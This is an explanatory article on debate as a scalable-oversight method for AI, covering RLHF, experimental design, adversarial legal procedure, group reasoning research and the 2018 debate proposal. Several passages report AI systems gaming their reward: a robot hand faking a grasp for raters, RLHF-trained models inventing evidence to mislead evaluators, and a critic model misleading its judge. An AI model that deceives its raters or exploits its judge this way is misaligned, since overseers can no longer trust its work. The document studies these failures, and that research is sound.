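# Debate as a method for eliciting truth and reasoning: AI oversight, debating models and classroom use

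## What debate before a judge is meant to do

In a debate, two sides argue for opposing answers to a question, usually before a judge who knows less about the subject than they do. Teachers have long used debate to train students in argument. It entered artificial intelligence (AI) research when Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other, so that people could supervise work too difficult for them to check directly.

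A typical experiment starts with a question that has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The researchers assign one answer to each debater, who must defend it whether or not they believe it. The debaters may be people or language models, which are AI systems that produce text. They write short arguments over several rounds and read each other's as they go. The judge, who is also a person or a model and defends neither side, then picks an answer. In a common variant, one model proposes an answer, a second model criticises it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. In both versions the researchers already know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge is right.

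Debate before a judge rests on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. A debater on the wrong side faces an opponent who knows the subject equally well and wants to win, and the judge may be able to follow a dispute over one weak point without mastering the whole subject. Only experiments can show whether this holds for a given judge and kind of question.

### Whose performance improves

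People who ask whether debate works may have different results in mind. They may want the judge to be right more often after a debate than without one. They may also want the debaters themselves to give better answers, such as a model that solves more mathematics problems after training by debate. Multi-agent debate is also meant to produce better answers, but it normally has no separate judge. Several models read one another's answers, revise their own and usually settle the matter by majority vote. In classrooms the goal is usually to improve the students' skill in argument. A teacher would measure that later and on a new topic, so it hardly matters which side won the practice debate.

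Success on one of these counts does not guarantee success on another. A judge's accuracy can rise even when no debater learns anything, since many experiments use finished models that receive no further training. Conversely, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe another group's experiment in which training by debate made a model's solutions more accurate, but the same model, in the critic's role, learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The training would have looked successful if only the solutions had been measured. Similarly, even if models gain no more from discussing a problem than from taking a vote, a weaker judge might still benefit from reading their arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, make this distinction explicitly and study only debates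 that end with a judge.

### Training on human approval

AI developers became interested in debate because of a weakness in how they train language models. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number, the reward, for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored higher. In chess the rules determine the reward, but nobody can write down a rule for "a helpful answer", so developers ask people to judge the answers instead.

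The method for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the version that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built for video games and simulated robots, a person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The program then trains to raise the reward model's score, and the cycle repeats with new clips. The reward model gives each clip a score r and converts scores into predicted choices with the formula

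P(person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Using a reward model saves a great deal of labour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the program accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

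Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same idea to GPT-3, an early large language model. Contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its outputs for the same request. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and then trained the language model to score highly on the reward model. The contractors preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original with 175 billion.

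All of this relies on raters who can tell good work from bad. In an early OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera. The raters approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. Because the researchers noticed the trick, they were able to fix the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

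On harder tasks, people may not notice when a model misleads them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and had people evaluate the outputs before and after training. The story evaluators had the text and three minutes per question. After training, they approved the model's answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points depending on the reward model, though the share of correct answers barely changed. With a reward model fitted to this task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The program evaluators had ten minutes, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

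This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. The size of the effect probably depends on the set-up. The models were small even for 2024, and the reward in the programming task was deliberately crude. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests. The evaluators also lacked time more than competence. Still, training on approval was enough to make the models mislead people, though nobody had instructed them to.

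### Scalable oversight

A rater who is short of time can take longer, but extra time does not solve the problem of evaluating a system more capable than any person. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor correctly evaluate the work of a more capable AI system, and debate is one of several candidates. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, stress that the supervision, whether labels, rewards or critiques, has to stay reliable after models reach and pass human level.

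Systems that surpass everyone at everything were not available for experiments, so Bowman and colleagues adopted a substitute test called sandwiching. The researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists grade the result at the end. Most debate experiments simplify this plan by replacing the specialists with an answer key. The problem has meanwhile become less hypothetical. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes scalable oversight as largely theoretical but says this may change soon, because models already generate vast amounts of code.

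### Opposed rewards

Debate gives the rater help from another copy of the model, which is capable enough to provide it. The worry is that this copy is no more trustworthy than the one being supervised. Debate addresses this through the way it rewards the two copies.

In a zero-sum game, each player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, gives a simple version for debate. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A receives a small positive reward and the debater for B a small negative one. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge is a model that votes eight times. If six votes go to the model that proposed the answer, that model receives 0.75 and its critic receives 0.25. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a theoretical paper from 2023, uses the general form of this rule, in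 which one side receives p, the probability that the judge accepts its case, and the other receives 1 − p. The payoffs in the last two examples add up to one instead of zero, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing the incentives.

Under such a rule, the debaters cannot both gain by deceiving the judge together within a single debate. A debater who spots an error in the other's case gains by exposing it, provided the judge can understand the error. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, the model receives no penalty for an error the rater misses, and no other party has a reason to report it.

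Self-play means training a model by having it compete against copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues train one model both to propose solutions and to criticise them, with roughly half of the examples in each round devoted to each role. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves at the same pace as the player. Irving and colleagues note that it has produced very strong programs for games such as Go and chess. The rules settle who wins those games, but debates are decided by a fallible judge, and debaters can also raise their reward by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, which is called judge hacking. Since the judge's verdict becomes the reward, many experiments skip training and first measure how often the verdict is right.

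### How to read a debate experiment

In an invented example, judges answer two-option questions correctly 60% of the time on their own, 65% after consultancy, and 75% after debate.

With two options, guessing is right half the time, so a judge who scores 50% has shown no knowledge. The 60% comes from direct answering, in which the judge sees only the question and the options. These judges evidently knew some of the answers already or found some of the wrong options implausible. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, point out that a model acting as judge may also have seen the material in its training data. Without the direct-answering figure, a reader might compare debate with guessing and credit it with 25 points when it added 15. Carro and colleagues get a similar check by asking each judge for an opinion before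 and after the debate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline. A single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions, but nobody argues the other side. In the invented example, talking to an adviser adds 5 points over working alone. Having an opponent present adds a further 10, assuming the researchers kept the amount of text and the adviser's skill about equal.

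The adviser in consultancy usually has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Michael and colleagues give two reasons for this. It keeps the two answers equally likely, as they are in debate, so the judge cannot score well just by trusting the adviser. It also imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Average accuracy can hide how much judges rely on the adviser. For example, judges who mostly believe the adviser could score 65% overall by being right 90% of the time when the adviser defends the truth and 40% of the time when the adviser does not (these figures are invented too).

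This design makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Real assistants do not argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so some researchers use open consultancy, in which the adviser defends the answer it would itself give. But a judge can then score well by accepting everything. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, this judge also scores 80%, better than the 75% after debate, but is useless as a source of rewards because every one of the adviser's errors earns full approval. For training, the judge must be able to tell the adviser's good answers from its bad ones. In the invented experiment, the 15 points between direct answering and debate are better evidence for debate than the 10 points between consultancy and debate, because debate is useful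 only if the judge does better with it than without it.

Some studies also report an upper reference point, such as the score of a judge who has all the evidence. If that score were 90%, debate would have closed half of the 30-point gap between the unaided judge and the fully informed one. The number of questions also matters. With 100 separate questions in each condition, debate's 10-point lead over consultancy has a standard error of about 6 points and could well be luck. With 1,000, the standard error falls to about 2 points, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

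### Lacking information and lacking ability

Every such experiment needs a judge who is in some way weaker than the debaters. The easiest way to get one is to create an information gap by withholding something from the judge. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a science-fiction story and showed the judge only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did the same with models as debaters. This setup is convenient because any competent reader who has not read the story can serve as the non-expert, and judges can seldom know the answer beforehand because the plot is invented.

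The alternative is to let everyone see the same material and choose a judge who is less able to reason about it. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with mathematics, logic and science questions, using weaker models to judge stronger ones. Carro and colleagues also gave their debaters no private text, and had a strong model argue before weaker models and lay people. An ability gap is harder to measure. Carro and colleagues infer it from their models' scores on standard tests, which they acknowledge is a limited measure.

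A judge who lacks information needs the missing passage. Once a debater quotes the line in which a character confesses to a theft, the judge may understand the matter as well as anyone, and Bowman notes that in a long enough debate the debaters would end up quoting the whole story. A judge who lacks ability may read every line of a faulty proof and still not see which step fails. The critic then has to break the flaw down into something the judge can check, and the judge has to check it instead of taking the critic's word. Elasky and colleagues observe that the advantage of debate in earlier work shrank when judges could read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. A good result with a hidden text is therefore weak evidence that debate helps a judge who reasons less well than the debaters. Bowman also accepts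 that his own version of debate fails if even the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge to follow.

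## Adversarial argument in courts, firms and groups before 2018

Long before anyone proposed debate for AI, economists, lawyers and psychologists studied whether people, such as judges and jurors, decide better after hearing opposing sides. In the adversary procedure of English and American courts, each party gathers and presents its own evidence, and the judge or jury mostly listens. In the inquisitorial procedure common in continental Europe, the judge leads the questioning.

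### Why interested parties may reveal the truth

People who want a particular decision have little reason to volunteer evidence against it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when a decision-maker can still learn the truth from them. In its model, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000. The seller has an inspection report that proves the value, and can show it or withhold it. A buyer who sees no report might offer the average, $3,000. Anyone selling a car worth $4,000 or $5,000 would then show the report. A buyer who realises this will offer only $2,000 for a car without a report, the average of the three remaining values. The seller of a $3,000 car then does better by showing the report, so the offer without a report falls to $1,500,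 and the seller of a $2,000 car shows the report too. Only the seller of the worst car still has no reason to show the report, so the buyer can infer that a car without one is worth $1,000. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling works only if the buyer knows that the seller has a report and wants a high price, and follows the whole chain of reasoning. If one seller in five never had the car inspected, unravelling stops early. The buyer then offers about $2,080 for a car without a report, and sellers with reports of $1,000 or $2,000 hide them. A naive buyer, who infers nothing from a missing report and always offers $3,000 without one, overpays for the $1,000 and $2,000 cars even when every seller has a report.

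A rival dealer who has the same report and wants the price to be low can protect the naive buyer. The rival shows the report whenever the car is worth less than $3,000, and the seller shows it whenever the car is worth more. The buyer pays the right price every time without having to infer anything. A second person who also wanted a high price would not help. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing parties, while an unsophisticated one benefits reliably only if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

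All of this depends on verifiable evidence. If the seller could print a false report at no cost, the buyer would learn nothing from seeing one.

### Burden of proof and the cost of searching

Often neither side can prove its case. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that the adversarial procedure still has an advantage, even over an arbitrator who is on average as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when neither side proves its case.

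A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can work. A company and a customer are equally likely to be in the right. The company can prove its case 80% of the time when it is right, and the customer 40% of the time. If neither offers proof, the arbitrator should rule against the company, which would probably have had proof if it were right. The arbitrator then makes a mistake only when the company is right but cannot prove it, which happens in 10% of cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and discovers the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties, has to guess in the other 40% of cases and is wrong in half of those, or 20% of all cases. In this example, relying on the two parties has no advantage if they are equally likely to have proof.

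In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) considered a decision-maker who needs people to look for evidence but cannot observe how hard they search and can pay them only according to the final decision. For example, a town might build a road, build a railway or do nothing. It builds a project if there is evidence for that project alone, and does nothing if there is evidence for both or for neither. Looking for evidence on one project costs $1,000 and succeeds half the time.

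Suppose the town hires a single investigator and pays a bonus whenever it builds something. The investigator earns the bonus half the time by investigating one project, and also half the time by investigating both, because evidence for both projects cancels out. The second search costs another $1,000 without raising the chance of a bonus, so no bonus is large enough to make it worthwhile. (An investigator who could hide evidence would gain from the second search, but only by suppressing one of two finds.) Suppose instead that the town hires one advocate for the road and one for the railway, and pays each only if that project goes ahead. If both search, each has a 25% chance of being the only one to find evidence. An advocate who does not search has no chance of being paid. Any bonus above $4,000 therefore gets both to search, although neither cares about a balanced result. A later paper,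 *Partisan Advocates*, also considers contracts that pay for the information itself, and finds that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

Other models are less favourable to the adversarial approach. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models an adversarial court that compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and an idealised neutral investigator who averages a whole sample. Neither method is always better. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) calculate that the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost, but they point out that each side's spending on investigation depends largely on what it can afford.

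### Experiments with mock trials

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker had already tested some of these ideas in the laboratory. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 law students to act as attorneys in a case about a tavern stabbing. The students bought facts from the experimenter at a price that rose with each one. Half were told to advance one party's interests and believed that their pay depended partly on the verdict. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also set the share of facts favouring the attorney's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

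Partisans searched harder only when the facts were against them, buying about 26 facts on average in that situation, compared with about 20 for neutral attorneys. They passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side, while neutral attorneys passed on roughly the mixture they had found. As a result, when only 25% of the available facts favoured one party, about 36% of the facts presented by two opposing partisans did. Two opposing partisans gave a balanced presentation when the facts were balanced. A partisan facing a neutral attorney shifted the evidence by about 10 percentage points in the partisan's favour, whatever the starting mixture. The judge received about the same total number of different facts under every arrangement.

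Lind and colleagues note that the extra help for the weaker side corrects the picture if the early evidence was unrepresentative by chance, but distorts it if the early evidence was accurate. The experiment only partly supports the idea that partisans gather more evidence. They searched more when losing, but the judge did not receive more facts.

In 1972, the same researchers published an experiment on the role of the judge. College students heard 50 statements about a similar tavern fight, half suggesting that the defendant had acted in lawful self-defence and half suggesting the opposite. The researchers had led some of the students to expect guilt. In the adversary version, two people read out 25 statements each, while in the other version one person read out all 50. The procedure made no significant difference to students without the prior expectation, but those who expected guilt convicted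 more often when one person read out all the statements.

In 1975 the legal scholar Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, objected that this result concerned bias, not truth. The invented case had no correct verdict, so the students who followed their bias might have been right. The students also had no reason to doubt the statements, which made the exercise more like closing arguments than the examination of witnesses. Real inquisitorial judges ask their own questions, but those in the experiment only listened. Damaska added that real adversary trials have drawbacks that the experiment left out. Lawyers can alter witnesses' memories while preparing them to testify, and a skilled cross-examiner can make reliable testimony look doubtful.

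### Planned disagreement in firms

Managers face a similar problem when they depend on a plan from their own experts. In 1969 the management scholar Richard Mason proposed dialectical inquiry. One group presents a plan and the assumptions behind it, another uses the same data to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the managers hear both before deciding. Mason tried the method in one company, without a comparison group, so he could not show that it improved decisions. Devil's advocacy is simpler, because the critic attacks the plan without having to offer another. The two methods roughly match the two forms of AI debate.

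In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Raters judged the recommendations and assumptions of groups that used either method to be better, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. A firm that needs people to carry out a decision may care as much about their satisfaction and acceptance as about a higher rating.

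Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis statistically combined many experiments on devil's advocacy. It found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) review of team conflict. In a paper on groups that meet in person or by computer, Valacich and Schwenk write that earlier research favoured both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates opposing plans, over uncontested expert advice. Uncontested advice is a weak baseline, similar to consultancy in debate experiments.

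It may also matter whether the critic is sincere. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who held a minority view with people assigned to argue it. Sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas in the rest of the group than any of three versions of the devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion. Debate experiments usually assign the sides, so they may lose some of this benefit. But Nemeth measured how well the listeners thought for themselves, and a judge who only has to choose between two answers may need less from the debaters.

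### Groups solving logic problems

Psychologists who study reasoning have an advantage over those who study trials and business plans because they can use problems with correct answers. The best-known problem is the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must choose the cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, since an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is on the back.

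When Moshman and Geil gave students this task in 1998, about 9% solved it alone, but between 70% and 80% succeeded in groups of five or six. At that individual rate, a group of that size has only about a 40% chance of including someone who can solve the task, so many groups must have worked out an answer that no member could have found alone. Later studies found smaller gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reports a rise from 9% to 50% in one case and from 20% to 63% in another. People can also learn from each other without cooperating. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced the discussion with auctions in which participants competed for money, and these participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups did.

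In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested whether groups simply follow whoever sounds most certain. They first tested 42 students individually, on problems such as how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, though 10 is the tempting answer.) Each student then read a short printed argument by an earlier participant. Students with a wrong answer switched in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, while those with the right answer switched in none of the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

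A larger experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell. Only 19 of 215 participants gave the right answer with a valid reason. Of 166 who said it was impossible to tell, 65 changed their minds after reading one argument for the right answer, and 62 of these could then justify it themselves. The most confident participants were no less likely to change their minds. When the researchers altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, it misled only 1 of 26 people who had answered correctly.

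The pattern held in live discussion among 22 groups of Swiss students. Eleven groups had at least one member who had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 adopted that member's answer. In four of them, the most confident member had initially been wrong. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Afterwards, 39% could solve two new problems of the same kind alone, so at least some had learned the reasoning as well as the answer.

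These results fit the theory Mercier and Sperber published in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They hold that the function of reasoning is to persuade others and to evaluate their arguments. People look mostly for support when they defend their own view, but are more demanding when somebody else is trying to convince them. A group can therefore reason well even if each member is one-sided. In the three-person puzzle, far more people could recognise a good argument than could produce one. This gap does not require a special faculty for argument, however, because checking a solution is often easier than finding it.

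Critics mainly dispute the evolutionary part of the theory. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but says it later came to serve reflection and decision-making. Another commentary, *Reasoning as a lie detection device*, proposes that people argue to show others that they are good at spotting lies and errors, and that any gain in shared knowledge is a side effect. The more serious problem for debate is that people's existing beliefs often influence how they evaluate arguments. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge earlier research showing this, and suggest that their argument was simple enough to convince some readers before they began looking for objections.

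### Answers that people can demonstrate

Researchers on group problem-solving distinguish intellective problems, whose answers can be shown to be correct within an agreed system such as logic or mathematics, from judgmental problems, whose answers cannot. Argument brings the clearest gains on intellective problems. A student who has solved the selection task can point to the 7 and ask what would follow if there were an A on the back. Judging the merits of a five-year business plan is a judgmental problem because no such demonstration can settle it.

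A group may not accept a correct answer even if it can be proved. According to Laughlin and Ellis, whose 1986 conditions Trouche and colleagues use, the other members must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. In a 1993 experiment by Levin and Druyan, 13-year-olds did worse after discussing a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which they had probably never learned. Confidence can also matter. When Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems in 1997, the pairs adopted the wrong answer in 7 of the 12 cases where the more confident partner was wrong.

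Some errors are also harder to expose than others. Massolo and colleagues asked Argentinian students whether conclusions followed from their premises. Groups did better than individuals overall, but worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where they averaged 0.99 correct out of 2, compared with 1.22 for people working alone. To reject such an argument, someone has to explain why a believable conclusion does not follow from the premises.

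Trouche and colleagues found a similar weakness among French 10-year-olds. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many children say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more seems to cancel the first gain. On two other arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a member who knew the answer adopted it. On the stamp problem, only 8 of 13 did, and confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed. The children who were right could add up the payments, but the researchers suspect they could not explain what was wrong with the other calculation.

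## The 2018 proposal to train AI by debate

Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal depends on debaters being able to show what is wrong with the other side's answer, and on judges noticing when they have done so. Some of the children with the stamp problem could not show what was wrong with the other side's answer.

Debate grew out of an earlier idea called amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers these, and the person combines the answers into a reply on which the model then trains. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalls that if a model explained a hard answer, people might then need an explanation of the explanation, and so on without end. AlphaGo, a program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, suggested a solution. If one model looks for flaws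 in an answer and another looks for flaws in the objections, they are playing a zero-sum game, and programs had become very good at such games.

Irving also saw an advantage of debate over amplification, in which a person has to think of the right smaller question. Members of a hiring committee, for example, may never ask whether a candidate's name is influencing them, but an opposing debater would have a reason to bring it up.

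### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who contributed the most useful true information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

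In the proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may both give the same one, so neither has to lie. If honesty is the best strategy, two skilled debaters should often agree from the start. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, to test whether a debater can win by lying.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. They also hope that self-play can bring models close to an equilibrium and keep them there. Finally, they hope the resulting models will be about as capable as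 models trained without any safety measures, since otherwise developers would have a reason to prefer the less safe method.

Debate is needed only during training. A model that has learned which answers survive criticism should open with a good one, so a user can just take its first answer. Irving says in the interview that users who want more assurance can either let the model simulate a thousand debates on the question or judge a few debates themselves.

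Since people could not judge every training debate, a reward model would judge most of them, as in RLHF. This works best if judging a debate is much easier than taking part in one. Otherwise, developers would need a trustworthy judge almost as capable as the debaters before they could train trustworthy debaters. Irving called this problem unresolved.

### Why one line of argument may be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which appeals to the judge because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further objection that might change the judge's mind, she concedes and Bob wins.

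A judge who stopped the debate as soon as they felt sure would have chosen Bali if they stopped before hearing about the passport, or Alaska if they stopped before hearing about the express service. The debate should therefore end when a debater has nothing useful left to add.

The two debaters left out almost everything relevant to the choice, including the beaches, the time of year and the cost. If each debater could choose among ten statements at every turn, four turns would allow 10,000 different debates, which form a branching tree. The judge reads only one of them, but it is still informative because both debaters were trying to win. If Alice had known a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, Alice would have used it, so the failure of the passport objection suggests that the others would have failed too. This inference is only as reliable as the debaters' predictions about which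 arguments would work.

Similarly, a beginner at Go cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good, because that depends on a vast number of possible continuations. But the beginner can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

The rules have to be stricter than in ordinary conversation to keep a debate to a single line of argument. If Alice responds to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Alice loses, because Bali was already a sufficient rebuttal to Alaska. A debater can also win by refuting a single point, however many the opponent made, whereas a team in competitive debating loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered.

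This approach suits a chain of reasoning, which fails if any step fails, but works less well for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, because refuting one of them changes little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They admit that people often find arguments about probability hard to judge.

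The same focus on one point could let a judge evaluate answers too long to read. In the interview, Irving imagines two debaters who each write a 300-page book. If one book contains a harmful argument, the other debater only has to point to it.

### What each added statement makes possible

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how far a limited judge could get with help from debaters. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program that makes no mistakes. The program runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. For a question of length 100, the square is 10,000, while a program whose steps doubled with each extra unit of length would need about 10³⁰ steps.

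Without debaters, the judge can settle only questions that such a program can answer by itself, which form the class P. In AI training, this corresponds to people writing correct answers for a model to imitate.

With one debater, the judge only has to check a proposed solution. A very large sudoku may take an extremely long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid for repeated numbers. Questions that a judge can settle by checking a solution form the class NP. RLHF is roughly at this level, because the model may find answers the rater could not, but the rater still has to recognise a good one.

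A second debater makes it possible to settle questions for which no solution is easy to check. Suppose a railway wants a timetable that still serves every station if any 10 of its 100 trains break down. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10 trains, far too many for the judge to test. Alice proposes a timetable, Bob names the 10 breakdowns that would do most damage, and the judge tests only those. If a suitable timetable exists, Alice can propose it and Bob cannot win. If none exists, Bob can defeat any proposal. In symbols, Alice can win if

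∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that there is a proposal x such that, for every objection y, the judge H sides with Alice on the question q.

A third statement lets Alice answer the objection, and a fourth lets Bob reply. Each extra statement moves the debate up one level of what computer scientists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

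Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The theorem assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. It also allows the judging procedure to be designed for the problem, whereas human judges already have their own ways of reasoning. Irving and colleagues call their theoretical arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem is a reason to think debate could work even when the judge's ability is limited, but it is not evidence that people are good enough judges.

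### Counting primes with a judge who can test only one number

The most concrete example in the paper is counting the prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves) in an enormous range. A judge can easily test one number but cannot check the whole range. The debaters can settle the count by repeatedly halving the range they disagree about.

There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until a single number is left.

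| Disputed range | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 below 8, 3 from 8 up | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 below 12, 2 from 12 up | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 below 14, 1 from 14 up | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. Wherever she had put the extra prime, her figures would have had to add up at every stage, so she would have ended up making a false claim about a single number. If Alice had truthfully claimed six, every later figure could have been true, and Bob would have had no error to challenge.

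Doubling the range adds only one round. About 20 rounds are enough for a million numbers, and 333 are enough for all numbers of up to 100 digits, which no computer could check one by one. In each round the judge only has to add two figures.

Bob, however, has to know which half contains the error. In the theory, Bob has unlimited computing power, so he can count. A real debater may be sure a conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step, a problem later researchers studied as "obfuscated arguments".

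The halving method can also check a long simulation if it has no random events. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob picks the half that contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. If the simulation includes random events, a dishonest debater can choose events that are each plausible but almost impossible together, such as a hundred coin flips that all land heads. An honest opponent could expose this by pointing to the total number of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a statistic always exists, and they left the problem open.

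### Debates about handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so the researchers tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, who saw only those pixels, six in one version and four in another.

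The judge was a neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. The debaters were not trained. A search program chose each move by trying out 10,000 continuations and using the judge to determine how each would end. The experiment therefore tested whether honesty wins when both sides play well with this judge, but not whether models can learn to play well.

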